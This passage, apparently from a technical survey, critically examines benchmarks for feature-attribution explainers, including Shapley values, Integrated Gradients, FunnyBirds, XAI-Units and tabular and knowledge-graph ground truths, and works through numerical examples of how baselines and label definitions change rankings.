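The two ways of writing "and" agree whenever a and b are 0 or 1, but they differ along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. The gradient of a²b at a fraction α of the way from the baseline is 2α² with respect to a and α² with respect to b, and these integrate to 2/3 and 1/3. More generally, a's share of the credit for aᵐbⁿ is m/(m + n), which is 99% for a⁹⁹b. The same happens with two small networks that both compute "and". Integrated Gradients divides the credit equally for ReLU(a + b − 1) but 2/3 to 1/3 for ReLU(2a + b − 2).

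The unequal split is a mistake if a and b are truth values, because a = 0.5 then has no meaning and the split depends only on how the formula is written. If a and b are quantities such as concentrations, ab and a²b are different formulas and should probably have different labels.

### Moving the baseline

Changing the baseline can alter even a yes/no label. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) use several tasks with known formulas. In one, a point in the unit square is positive if its distance from the centre (0.5, 0.5) is between about 0.235 and 0.465, so the positive points form a ring.

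The point (0.85, 0.5) lies on the ring, directly to the right of the centre. If the baseline is the centre, the vertical coordinate already has its baseline value, so it gets 0 and the horizontal coordinate gets 1. If the baseline is the corner (0, 0), moving either coordinate to 0 takes the point off the ring, so both removal effects are 1 and both Shapley values are 1/2. Changing only the baseline therefore changes the vertical coordinate from irrelevant to as important as the horizontal one.

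Passemiers and colleagues rescale the features to run from −1 to 1 and use 0, the centre of the ring, as the baseline. Their benchmark avoids the problem by using an easier test. It averages the sizes of the attributions over many points and checks whether the two coordinates rank above random decoy features, with up to 2,048 features in total and 1,000 samples. Even so, they found that methods based on neural networks were far from reliable. TreeShap, which computes Shapley values for models made of decision trees, was among the best performers.

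Many explainers replace an absent input with random values from the data instead of a fixed baseline. The labels then depend on how common each value is. Suppose a is 1 in 90% of cases, b is 1 in 10%, and the two are independent. The average output of "a and b" is then 0.09, which leaves 0.91 to explain at (1, 1). If a is added first, it contributes 0.01 and b contributes 0.9. If b is added first, it contributes 0.81 and a contributes 0.1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.055 for a and 0.855 for b, so the rare condition gets nearly all the credit.

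### An input that only removes noise

Correlated inputs raise a harder question. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with a signal s and an unrelated disturbance d:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The task is to recover s, and the model x₁ − x₂ does so perfectly. For example, x₁ could be a recording of a voice and the hum of a room, and x₂ a recording of only the hum. The second recording contains no information about the voice, but the model needs it to remove the hum from the first. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

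Because the model is linear, removal effects, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the contributions x₁ and −x₂ if the baseline is 0. These contributions can still look strange, as the table shows for a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 2 or −2. The table assumes that s and d are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Definition of contribution | x₁, x₂ if d = 2 | x₁, x₂ if d = −2 |
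|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | 3, −2 | −1, 2 |
| Shapley value, with absent inputs averaged given the known ones | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| What each input says about s on its own | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 |

The model's output is 1 in every case. With d = −2, the input that contains the signal gets −1 and the input that contains only noise gets 2. The Shapley values in the second row account for the correlation but still give x₂ three times as much credit as x₁. Only the method in the third row gives x₂ zero, because it scores each input alone, and its values do not add up to the output.

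In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an explainer should give a feature a non-zero attribution only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. By this standard, x₂ is irrelevant, and all the explainers in the first two rows of the table are wrong to give it a non-zero attribution.

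Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show what can go wrong if a reader takes such attributions at face value. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Without noise, a reading of 125 fits a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, but it also fits a diabetic who ate none. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and the Shapley value of a high C is negative. Someone could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

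*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what several common explainers return on a classification problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. When the noise in the two features is correlated, gradients, LIME and Shapley values computed with either kind of average all assign importance to the suppressor. A method called Pattern does not, because it uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Ignoring sign, the suppressor's weight is c · s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. The suppressor's weight can therefore be the larger of the two. For example, it is 2.4 times as large when the correlation is 0.8 and s₁ is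 three times s₂.

Removal tests cannot determine whether x₂ should count as relevant. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a benchmark that bases its labels on removal tests would mark it as relevant.

### Should the noise input count as relevant?

Chen and colleagues' case for explanations that are true to the model suggests a reply, although they did not write about suppressors. The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂, so raising x₂ by 1 in the input and leaving x₁ unchanged lowers the output by 1. An explainer that assigned x₂ zero attribution would misreport how this model responds to its inputs.

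Their own experiment supports this for a practical purpose. They trained a model on data from the lender LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value, one true to the model and the other true to the data. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the values that are true to the model. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the values that are true to the data.

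Haufe and colleagues have a good answer to the argument about changing x₂. In the real world, a change in the disturbance would also change x₁, and the model's output would stay the same. The output falls by 1 only if someone edits x₂ in the table but not x₁. They also give an example from hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that if a model uses a watermark in images only to cancel noise, "correcting" the model could make it less accurate for no benefit.

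The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to drop unused features needs to know which features the model uses. For testing whether an explainer describes a particular network, labeling x₂ as 1 seems right to me only if the label means "the output depends on x₂".

 For someone who wants to learn about diabetes from the model, 0 is the better label for the breakfast.

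The association property is also limited as a source of labels. Consider the rule "exactly one of a and b is 1", where a and b are independent and each is 1 half the time. Neither input alone helps predict the answer, so under the property neither can be credited, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at features one at a time is not enough. They propose a Shapley value in which the other features are set from outside rather than observed, which cuts their links to their usual causes. The breakfast then gets no credit, and neither does x₂ in the microphone example. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which is rarely available for real data.

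The property also doesn't specify how important each input is. Wilming and colleagues consider a suppressor that contains a small part of the signal, and concede that it is unclear what its true importance should be, except that it isn't zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) builds a benchmark on this definition of importance, and many popular explainers did poorly on it.

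### What the axioms settle

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values. Suppose a model returns x₂, and x₁ has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. If the explainer averages over x₂ given the known value of x₁, knowing x₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. If the explainer instead draws the absent input independently of the known one, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

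Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, object to the first answer because the model never uses x₁. They propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires such a feature to get 0. Others object to the second answer because breaking the correlation means testing the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider the existence of two versions an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values in explanations.

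Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, where they prove that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, methods such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. Two models with one input, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², help show why. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any method whose attributions add up to the change in output gives x a contribution of 1. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88, so the attribution is correct for both models but doesn't show which way the output will move.

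Chen and colleagues defend Shapley values by pointing out that the axioms determine a unique answer once someone has specified v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. The choice of v depends on the purpose, as *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also argues.

This defence is strong for benchmarks, because the Shapley value of a given model with a given value function v is an exact label. It is weaker against Bilodeau and colleagues' argument, since an exact answer to one question may be useless for another. It also does not settle whether to adopt the Shapley axioms or those behind Integrated Gradients.

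### Exact Shapley values of a trained model

Liu and colleagues use Shapley values as the reference in their benchmark, XAI-Bench. They generate features from a known distribution, such as a normal distribution in which every pair of features has the same correlation. They then compute the target with a formula, which may be a weighted sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, or a sum of curves or steps. They train a model on these data and compute the Shapley values of the model, not of the formula, so the reference values remain valid even if the model has learned the formula badly.

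The known distribution matters because each Shapley value requires averages over the absent features given the present ones. With real data, researchers can only estimate these averages, often from very few similar cases.

On a neural network trained with correlations of 0.5 and a sum of curves as the target, the average Pearson correlations with the exact Shapley values were:

| Explainer | Correlation |
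|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 |
| SHAP | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.711 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 |
| breakDown | −0.127 |

SHAP and SHAPR both estimate Shapley values, but SHAP assumes the features are independent, while SHAPR accounts for their correlation. The library can compute labels with the correlation either kept or broken. If the labels used here keep the correlation, part of SHAPR's lead comes from using the same definition as the reference, and labels that break it might favour SHAP. SHAPR also came first on generated data that imitate a real wine-quality dataset, with 0.945 against 0.825.

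An explainer's ranking also depends on the score used. breakDown did worse than random numbers here but came first on a test called monotonicity, which adds features in order of attribution and checks how the output changes. Another test correlates the attributions with the effects of removing features. Liu and colleagues write the formula with absolute values on the removal effects but not on the attributions, so an explainer that correctly returned effects of (5, −3, 1) would get a correlation of only 0.5.

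### Weights as labels for images

Guidotti, in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021), generates synthetic classifiers whose reasons are known by design. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth to evaluate image models*, note that his image tasks contain a single pattern, so they test only whether an explanation points to the right place. To test the values too, they draw images with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses and compute a target from the counts:

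F = 0.55 · g₁ + 0.27 · g₂ + 0.18 · g₃

Each g is the count of one shape, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights are the labels for the shapes. A second formula replaces each g with sin(πg/2) but keeps the same weights as labels.

This works well for the weighted sum. If the scaling divides each count by 2, removing a circle lowers the target by 0.275 and removing a square lowers it by 0.135, which is the same ratio as the weights. With the sine, the effects no longer keep this ratio, because the first circle adds more than the second. In an image with two circles and one square, removing a circle lowers the target by 0.161 and removing the square lowers it by 0.191. The labels are still 0.55 for a circle and 0.27 for a square, so an explainer that reported the removal effects correctly would rank the shapes in the opposite order from the labels.

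The classification task has a similar problem. An image belongs to class 1 if g₁ − 0.5 · g₂ is at least 0, which the team describes as having more objects of the first kind than of the second. Since an image has at most two of each, the rule actually means "at least one object of the first kind or none of the second", and even an empty image belongs to class 1. The team noticed that the explanations were worst for images where hiding every object left the output unchanged, and attributed this to the limits of hiding objects. The rule itself seems responsible, since hiding every object in a class 1 image can never change its class.

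To check the labels, the team compared them with explanations from a version of LIME that tries every combination of visible objects. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one map has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. On the weighted sum of shapes, the distance was 0.047 when LIME explained the formula and 0.073 when it explained a trained network. With the smallest number of samples, LIME's distance was 0.872.

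Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the labels are correct. LIME's agreement with the labels is encouraging for the weighted sum, but the check is partly circular because it uses an explainer to test labels that are meant to test explainers. LIME also fits a weighted sum to whatever it explains, so it is likely to agree with labels that are weights.

### Hand-built models as unit tests

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues pair each generator of synthetic tables with a hand-built network to avoid uncertainty about what a trained network has learned. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour. For the simplest behaviour, a weighted sum, six of the seven explainers had a mean squared error of 0.000 and the seventh had 0.005.

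One of the tests exposed a software error. Some of its inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. The explainer DeepLIFT should give them no credit, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. The team traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to 0. The result doesn't depend on the rule for dividing credit, because these inputs have no effect under any definition.

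The team has to choose how to define the labels for interacting features, and its choice differs between two tests. Each test has a number x and a switch c, and the team derives the labels by removing one and then the other. In the "conflicting" test, the switch cancels the number, and the team removes the switch first. In the "interacting" test, the switch changes the number's weight, and the team removes the number first. The table works through one case of each.

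| Case | Output | Labels of x, c | Labels in the opposite order | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 cancels x = 3 | 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| c = 1 raises the weight of x = 2 from 1 to 3 | 6 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

In the second case, the switch triples the output and gets a label of 0. If the team had used the order from the first test, the switch would have received most of the credit.

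These choices affect the ranking of explainers. On the conflicting test with the hand-built network, the three gradient-based methods each had an error of 0.175. Lee and colleagues explain that these methods give 0 to both features when one cancels the other. Removing the features in the opposite order would produce those same zeros as labels. Shapley Value Sampling had an error of 0.055. If the cancellation is complete, exact Shapley values miss each label by half as much as the zeros do, so their squared error would be a quarter of 0.175, or 0.044. Most of the 0.055 would therefore come from how Shapley values are defined, not from errors in estimating them. On the interacting test, the gradient-based methods had an error of 0.000 and Shapley Value Sampling had 0.073.

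The choice of baseline undermines another test, which covers inputs for which a value of 0 is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0. The team says that explainers should ideally give these inputs credit. But the labels are calculated by comparing the output before and after setting the feature to 0, so a feature that is already 0 gets a label of 0. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT get a perfect score on this test, even though they give such a feature no credit when the baseline is 0.

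In the text task, where the labels are only a mask, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with one fixed token whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions responded correctly to the trigger every time. An explainer that removes one token at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger word in the more aggressively trained version, but a share of only 0.078 in the other. The mask is the same for both, so it can't be used to tell whether the explainer failed on the second version or whether that version's output also depended on the surrounding words.

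For "and" and "or", the team uses an all-false baseline when the output is true and an all-true baseline when it is false. True is encoded as 1 and false as −1. The inputs that differ from the baseline share the change in output equally. If all ten inputs to "and" are true, the output differs from the baseline output by 2, so each input gets 0.2. If three of the ten are false, those three share the change and the other seven get 0. With this baseline, the equal shares are also the Shapley values.

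KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets, nevertheless had an error of 0.355 on "and", while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had an error of 0.000. If all 1,024 combinations of ten truth values are equally common, an explainer that returned 0 for every input would have an error of only about 0.09. If KernelSHAP used the same baseline, a different definition of credit can't explain KernelSHAP's error, so its estimates must have been poor.

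The library can also build a network for any formula made of "and", "or" and "not", but it supplies no reference attributions for these networks. Lee and colleagues explain that they could not find a suitable baseline for formulas in general.

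## Labels measured by removing parts of synthetic objects

Researchers have to measure how much a beak or a wing adds to an image classifier's output, because no formula gives the amount. They can do this by removing the part and checking how far the output falls. But painting over a beak with grey pixels creates an image unlike any in the network's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-rendered birds whose parts can be removed cleanly.

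Each bird has a plain body, which is never removed, and five exchangeable parts. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations. The team picked 50 combinations at random as classes and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

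To remove a part, the program renders the scene again without it. The team also removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images so that the networks would be familiar with such images. A bird with missing parts can fit several classes, so every class that contains all the remaining parts counts as correct and gets the same target probability. If four classes have the beak and tail that are still visible, each gets 1/4. *Tell me why* (2025), which evaluates networks designed to explain themselves, uses FunnyBirds because deleting pixels from ordinary photographs would distort the results.

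The reference label for each part is how much the logit, the network's score for the bird's class before conversion into a probability, changes when that part is removed. The labels are therefore graded, can be negative, and reflect the model's behavior.

### Finding the parts and ordering them

Most of the explainers return one value per pixel, and Hesse and colleagues add up the values inside each part. For yes/no tests, a part counts as important if its total exceeds a set percentage of the attribution in the whole image. In an example from *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), the beak gets 488 and the eyes get 74, which puts the eyes below the cutoff. Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct conversion. Four of their tests use only the resulting list of important parts:

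- How much of a set of parts that is enough to identify the class does the list include?
- Does the prediction stay the same if only the listed parts remain?
- Does the prediction change if the listed parts disappear?
- Does the list leave out parts whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%?

Several sets of parts may each be enough to identify a class. The first test uses the set that best matches the explanation, much as McCloskey and colleagues keep the best score across alternative labellings. The four results together make up a completeness score.

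A fifth test, target sensitivity, uses two other classes that each share two parts with the bird. It checks whether the parts shared with each class get more credit when the explainer explains that class than when it explains the other.

Only the sixth test, single deletion, uses the graded labels:

SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) · Σₙ ρₙ

Here N is the number of images, and ρₙ is Spearman's correlation between the five part totals and the five removal effects in image n. The score is 1 for the right order, 0 for a full reversal, and 0.5 on average for random orders.

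The team tested 24 combinations of explainer and network. The last column of the table shows the single deletion score converted back into an average correlation.

| Explainer | Network | Completeness | Single deletion | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BagNet (built in) | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
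| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Input × Gradient | ViT-B/16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| ProtoPNet (built in) | ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.52 |

Explainers find the important parts far more reliably than they order them by importance. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients did well on every yes/no test but ordered the parts only slightly better than random. A benchmark with binary labels would have missed this weakness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that explainers may be unable to convey relative importance, or that a single number per part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

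BagNet's result gives some support to the second explanation. BagNet scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so it comes closer than the other networks to treating each part on its own. It had the best overall result, although its average correlation was only 0.52.

ProtoPNet compares patches of the image with stored patches from the training data. Its correlation is clearly negative. The team found that 26.3% of the patches it selected touched no part of the bird, but this should make the order random rather than reversed. The conversion into part totals may also contribute.

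The table leaves out LIME, which scores 0 on single deletion for all three networks. Hesse and colleagues treat its output as a yes/no map with no part totals and enter 0 for the missing result. But an explainer that reverses the order of the parts in every image would also score 0, so 0.5 would be a fairer value for one that doesn't give an order.

Discarding the signs of Integrated Gradients by taking absolute values changed single deletion by at most 0.06, and for one of the three networks it improved the score slightly. But target sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50, and from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT-B/16. The team suggests that negative values help to identify regions that don't belong to the class in question.

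### When four parts are enough

When two parts are redundant because each can identify the bird, removing either one alone has an effect of 0, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit between them. This matters a lot for FunnyBirds, because its classes use only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts.

Each bird differs in exactly one part from 3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21 other combinations. If the other 49 classes are a random draw from the remaining 2,591 combinations, there is about a 67% chance that none of them is among those 21. So for about two thirds of the classes, any four parts should be enough to identify the bird. For those classes, a perfect classifier would give the right class a probability of 1 whichever part was missing, and all five removal effects on the probability would be 0.

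Hesse and colleagues measure the effect of removing each part on the logit, which can fall even if the probability hardly changes. In that case, the labels reflect how much surplus evidence the network takes from each part, which the task doesn't determine. If the five effects are all small, their order may depend on minor details of the network, which could be another reason for the low correlations. The average scores are at least stable, since the single deletion score changed by at most 0.031 when the team trained three of the networks a second time and checked two explainers on each.

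The logit has another weakness as a scale. Networks usually calculate probabilities from the differences between the classes' logits. If removing the tail lowers all 50 logits by 2, the tail's label is 2 even though no probability changes.

Hesse and colleagues say their labels assume a simplified model that processes each part individually, and they acknowledge that the real network need not work this way. They defend the assumption by saying that most explainers also give each part a single number.

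### Silhouettes and outlines

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. For the silhouettes, they turn the bird black and white, which leaves 47 of the 50 classes because some differ only in colour. They keep most of a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and train two new layers at the end. The resulting model reaches an F1 score of 0.89.

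The team turns each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre, which gives up to 1,251 values. The MultiRocket classifier applies many random filters to the series and passes the results to a linear model. It reached an F1 score of only 0.63, but the team argues that the labels are still valid because they are faithful to the model.

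The new framework removes parts less cleanly than the original. Hesse and colleagues never remove the body, but the new framework lists it as a sixth part, and removing it would produce an image unlike any in the original training data. The framework also removes a part from a silhouette by setting its pixels to 0. If an eye lies inside the outline of the head, this leaves a hole, whereas a bird rendered without the eye would have the same silhouette.

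In the time series, removing a part also changes the length of the outline. Suppose a wing takes up 200 points and the edge of the body behind it 60. Removing the wing moves everything after it 140 steps earlier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each time step refers to the same place on the bird, but this only keeps the distances from the centre comparable. The label therefore includes the effect of the shift, while an explainer that masks the wing's time steps leaves the rest of the series in place.

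Baselines and removal cause problems in time series generally. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) investigates why evaluations that change the input can give different results for different predicted classes.

### Nine explainers on three kinds of data

The table gives SIM (higher is better), then the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). RISE hides random regions of the input and records the output. T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE fits a decision tree to the model's behaviour around one case. The two variants of T-SHAP count as separate explainers.

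| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 / 1.915 | 0.522 / 0.790 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 / 1.217 | 0.442 / 0.907 | 0.560 / 3.806 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 / 1.551 | 0.007 / 5.315 | 0.601 / 2.315 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 / 1.055 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 / 1.784 | – |
| Gradient | 0.378 / 1.903 | – | 0.980 / 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 / 1.895 | – | 0.636 / 2.011 |
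| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 / 1.905 | – | 0.642 / 1.983 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 / 1.204 |

On time series, RISE came first on both scores and on the team's variant of AUROC, where it scored 0.709. The team suggests that KernelSHAP did badly because it treats each time step as an independent feature and because they gave it only a small set of background examples to keep the computation feasible.

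Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report no baseline for an uninformative explanation, so scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. If the labels were spread evenly over 40% of the time steps, an explainer that gave every step the same value would have a SIM of 0.40 and a divergence of 0.92, close to the results for LIME and the window variant of T-SHAP.

The silhouette scores also depend on how the attribution is spread within a part, because the framework gives every pixel of a part the same label. If an explainer gives a 100-pixel part the right total but concentrates it on ten pixels, SIM is 0.1. Large parts also count for more. If a wing has 1,000 pixels with a label of 1 and a beak has 100 pixels with a label of 2, the wing gets 83% of the total label, although removing the beak has twice the effect. Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the attributions within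 each part before comparing them.

Some of the silhouette results look wrong or at least odd. KernelSHAP's SIM has a standard deviation of 1.210, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The same standard deviation is given for its divergence, so this may be a copying error. Gradient has an average SIM of 0.378 with a standard deviation of 0.427, which means that at least two thirds of the images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. Yet its score on the AUROC variant was at chance, 0.500, and hardly varied. An explainer that ranks the pixels at random should not match the reference closely in any image, unless both maps are almost flat, which could happen when no single removal changes the output.

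### What the scores do with negative labels

Removing a part sometimes raises the output, which gives the part a negative label. Neither SIM nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence is meant for negative values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the maps in one figure, but they don't state what they do before computing the scores.

If they kept the signs, the divergence could rank a wrong explanation above a perfect one. Take labels of (0.6, 0.5, −0.1), which add up to 1. An explainer that returns exactly these values has a divergence of 0. One that returns (0.55, 0.46, −0.01) has

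0.6 · log(0.6/0.55) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.46) − 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) = −0.14

which counts as better because lower is better. If the third attribution is positive, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number and has no value.

SIM depends on how the evaluator scales the lists. If the absolute values add up to 1, as in (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), a perfect explanation scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. An explanation of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the wrong sign on the third part, also scores 0.8. Taking absolute values first makes both scores valid again but, as usual, hides errors in sign. Spearman's correlation, which FunnyBirds uses, works with negative labels.

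### Lowering a feature by one hundredth

The tabular version starts from artificial functions that Cortez and Embrechts designed to test measures of importance for a whole dataset. An early example, from Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, is

y = 0.7 · sin(πx₁/2000) + 0.3 · sin(πx₂/2000)

with a third input that has no effect. They put the impact of x₁ at about 70% and checked whether a measure ranked x₁ above x₂ and gave x₃ zero. Varying one input at a time, with the others at their averages, gave good rankings only when the target was a number. Varying all three together also worked in most of the classification tests. In a later paper, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, they used five regression and five classification tasks.

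A figure of 70% for the whole dataset can't serve as a label for a single case. If x₁ is 0, for instance, its term is 0 whatever its weight. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore measure importance separately for each case. They use a classification rule with three features between 0 and 1:

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Each feature can take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A network trained on about four million samples reached an F1 score of 0.98. The label for a feature is the drop in the network's output when the feature falls by one step, for example from 0.50 to 0.49.

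The team gives good reasons for such a small step. It requires no outside baseline to represent an absent feature, and the network could have seen the changed input in training. The method also works for other functions. The one exception is a feature that is already 0, since it has no lower step.

But a small step measures the slope at one point, not how much the feature contributes. At x₁ = 1, the first term is 0.5 · sin(π/2) = 0.5. At x₁ = 0.99, the term is 0.49994, so the step changes the sum by only about 0.00006. The table shows all three terms of the sum for the input (1, 0.5, 0.5).

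| Feature | Contribution measured from 0 | Share | Effect of one step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.500 | 65% | 0.00006 | 1% |
| x₂ = 0.5 | 0.177 | 23% | 0.00280 | 66% |
| x₃ = 0.5 | 0.088 | 12% | 0.00140 | 33% |

The sum is 0.765, above the threshold of 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower the sum to 0.265 and change the class, while setting x₃ to 0 would leave the class unchanged. Yet the effect of one step is about 23 times as large for x₃ as for x₁. If the network's output depends only on this sum, the shares in the last column stay almost the same, because the slope of the output multiplies all three effects by nearly the same factor.

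The last column shows what a slightly lower value would do, but it doesn't explain why the case is in this class. Far from the threshold, it may not show even the effect of a lower value, because the network's probability can be so close to 0 or 1 that a single step has no measurable effect to divide into shares.

### A reference that is also an explainer

The explainer Occlusion also measures removal effects. If it could use the FunnyBirds renderer to remove parts, it would get a perfect score on single deletion whenever the labels were not all equal. Exact Shapley values might not, even though they also describe the network correctly.

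Suppose the output is 1 if a wing and a tail are both present, plus 1 if there is a beak. Removing any of the three parts lowers the output by 1, so each gets a third of the reference. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives the beak half of the total. SIM between the two sets of shares is 0.83, and the 0.17 shortfall from a perfect score comes entirely from the choice of definition.

For images, this circularity is less serious than it sounds, because explainers normally receive only pixels and have no renderer. The benchmark therefore tests how well they estimate the effect of a clean removal they cannot perform, which is reasonable to test. Similarity to the reference also doesn't guarantee success. RISE, which also hides regions, had the highest single deletion score, 0.79 on ViT-B/16, but scored only 0.56 on ResNet-50.

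With the tables, the circularity determines most of the result. Gradient scores each feature by the slope of the output, and the label is approximately that slope times 0.01. Scaling both lists to sum to 1 removes the factor. At (1, 0.5, 0.5), the exact slopes of the sum give shares of 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which have a SIM of 0.99 with the one-step labels. Gradient's average SIM in the experiment was 0.980.

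Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP all used a baseline of 0, so they measure something closer to the left-hand side of the table. Estimation error probably explains little of KernelSHAP's low score, since three features have only eight subsets and it took 25 samples. In the example, a perfect account of what each feature adds relative to 0 has a SIM of 0.36, while an explainer that gave each feature one third regardless of the case would get 0.68.

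Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark because it relies on the assumption that LIME's explanations are correct. Their own tabular labels come close to relying on the same assumption about Gradient. If the labels for this case were the contributions measured from 0, Gradient's SIM would fall from 0.99 to 0.35, while Integrated Gradients applied to the sum would score 1.

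## Relevance graded by people

People can grade relevance by rating explanations or by marking the parts they consider important. *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, AAAI 2022) uses ratings for a task where one prediction can have several correct explanations.

The task is link prediction in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Louis has parent Marie". A graph network learns from the known triples and estimates the probability that a missing one is true. An explanation is a small set of other triples that led to the prediction.

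### Several correct explanations for one link

The team's dataset, FrenchRoyalty-200k, has more than 200,000 triples about the French royal family and covers six relations. A reasoning program derives links from rules and records the triples that triggered each rule as the reference explanation. Some rules always hold, but others need more information. For example, a shared parent makes someone a brother only if he is male. The program applies this second kind of rule only to links already known to be true, so these rules add explanations but no false facts. The number of possible explanations ranges from three for a spouse to nine for a parent.

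The rules determine which explanations are valid, but not which are better, so the team asked 42 people of 11 nationalities, some with a background in computer science, to score each kind of explanation. The team then averaged the scores, scaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and rounded them to the nearest tenth. It isn't entirely clear what the scores measure. Halliwell (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, writes that users rated how intuitive an explanation was, while the abstract of *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* refers to their understanding of it, and people can understand an explanation without finding it intuitive.

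Ordinary precision and recall would give a perfect score to any explanation that exactly matches a valid one, however unintuitive it is. Halliwell and colleagues therefore adapt two measures from Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2002), in *Using graded relevance assessments in IR evaluation*, who wanted search engines to get more credit for finding highly relevant documents:

generalised precision = Σ r(d) over the retrieved documents / number of retrieved documents

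generalised recall = Σ r(d) over the retrieved documents / Σ r(d) over all documents

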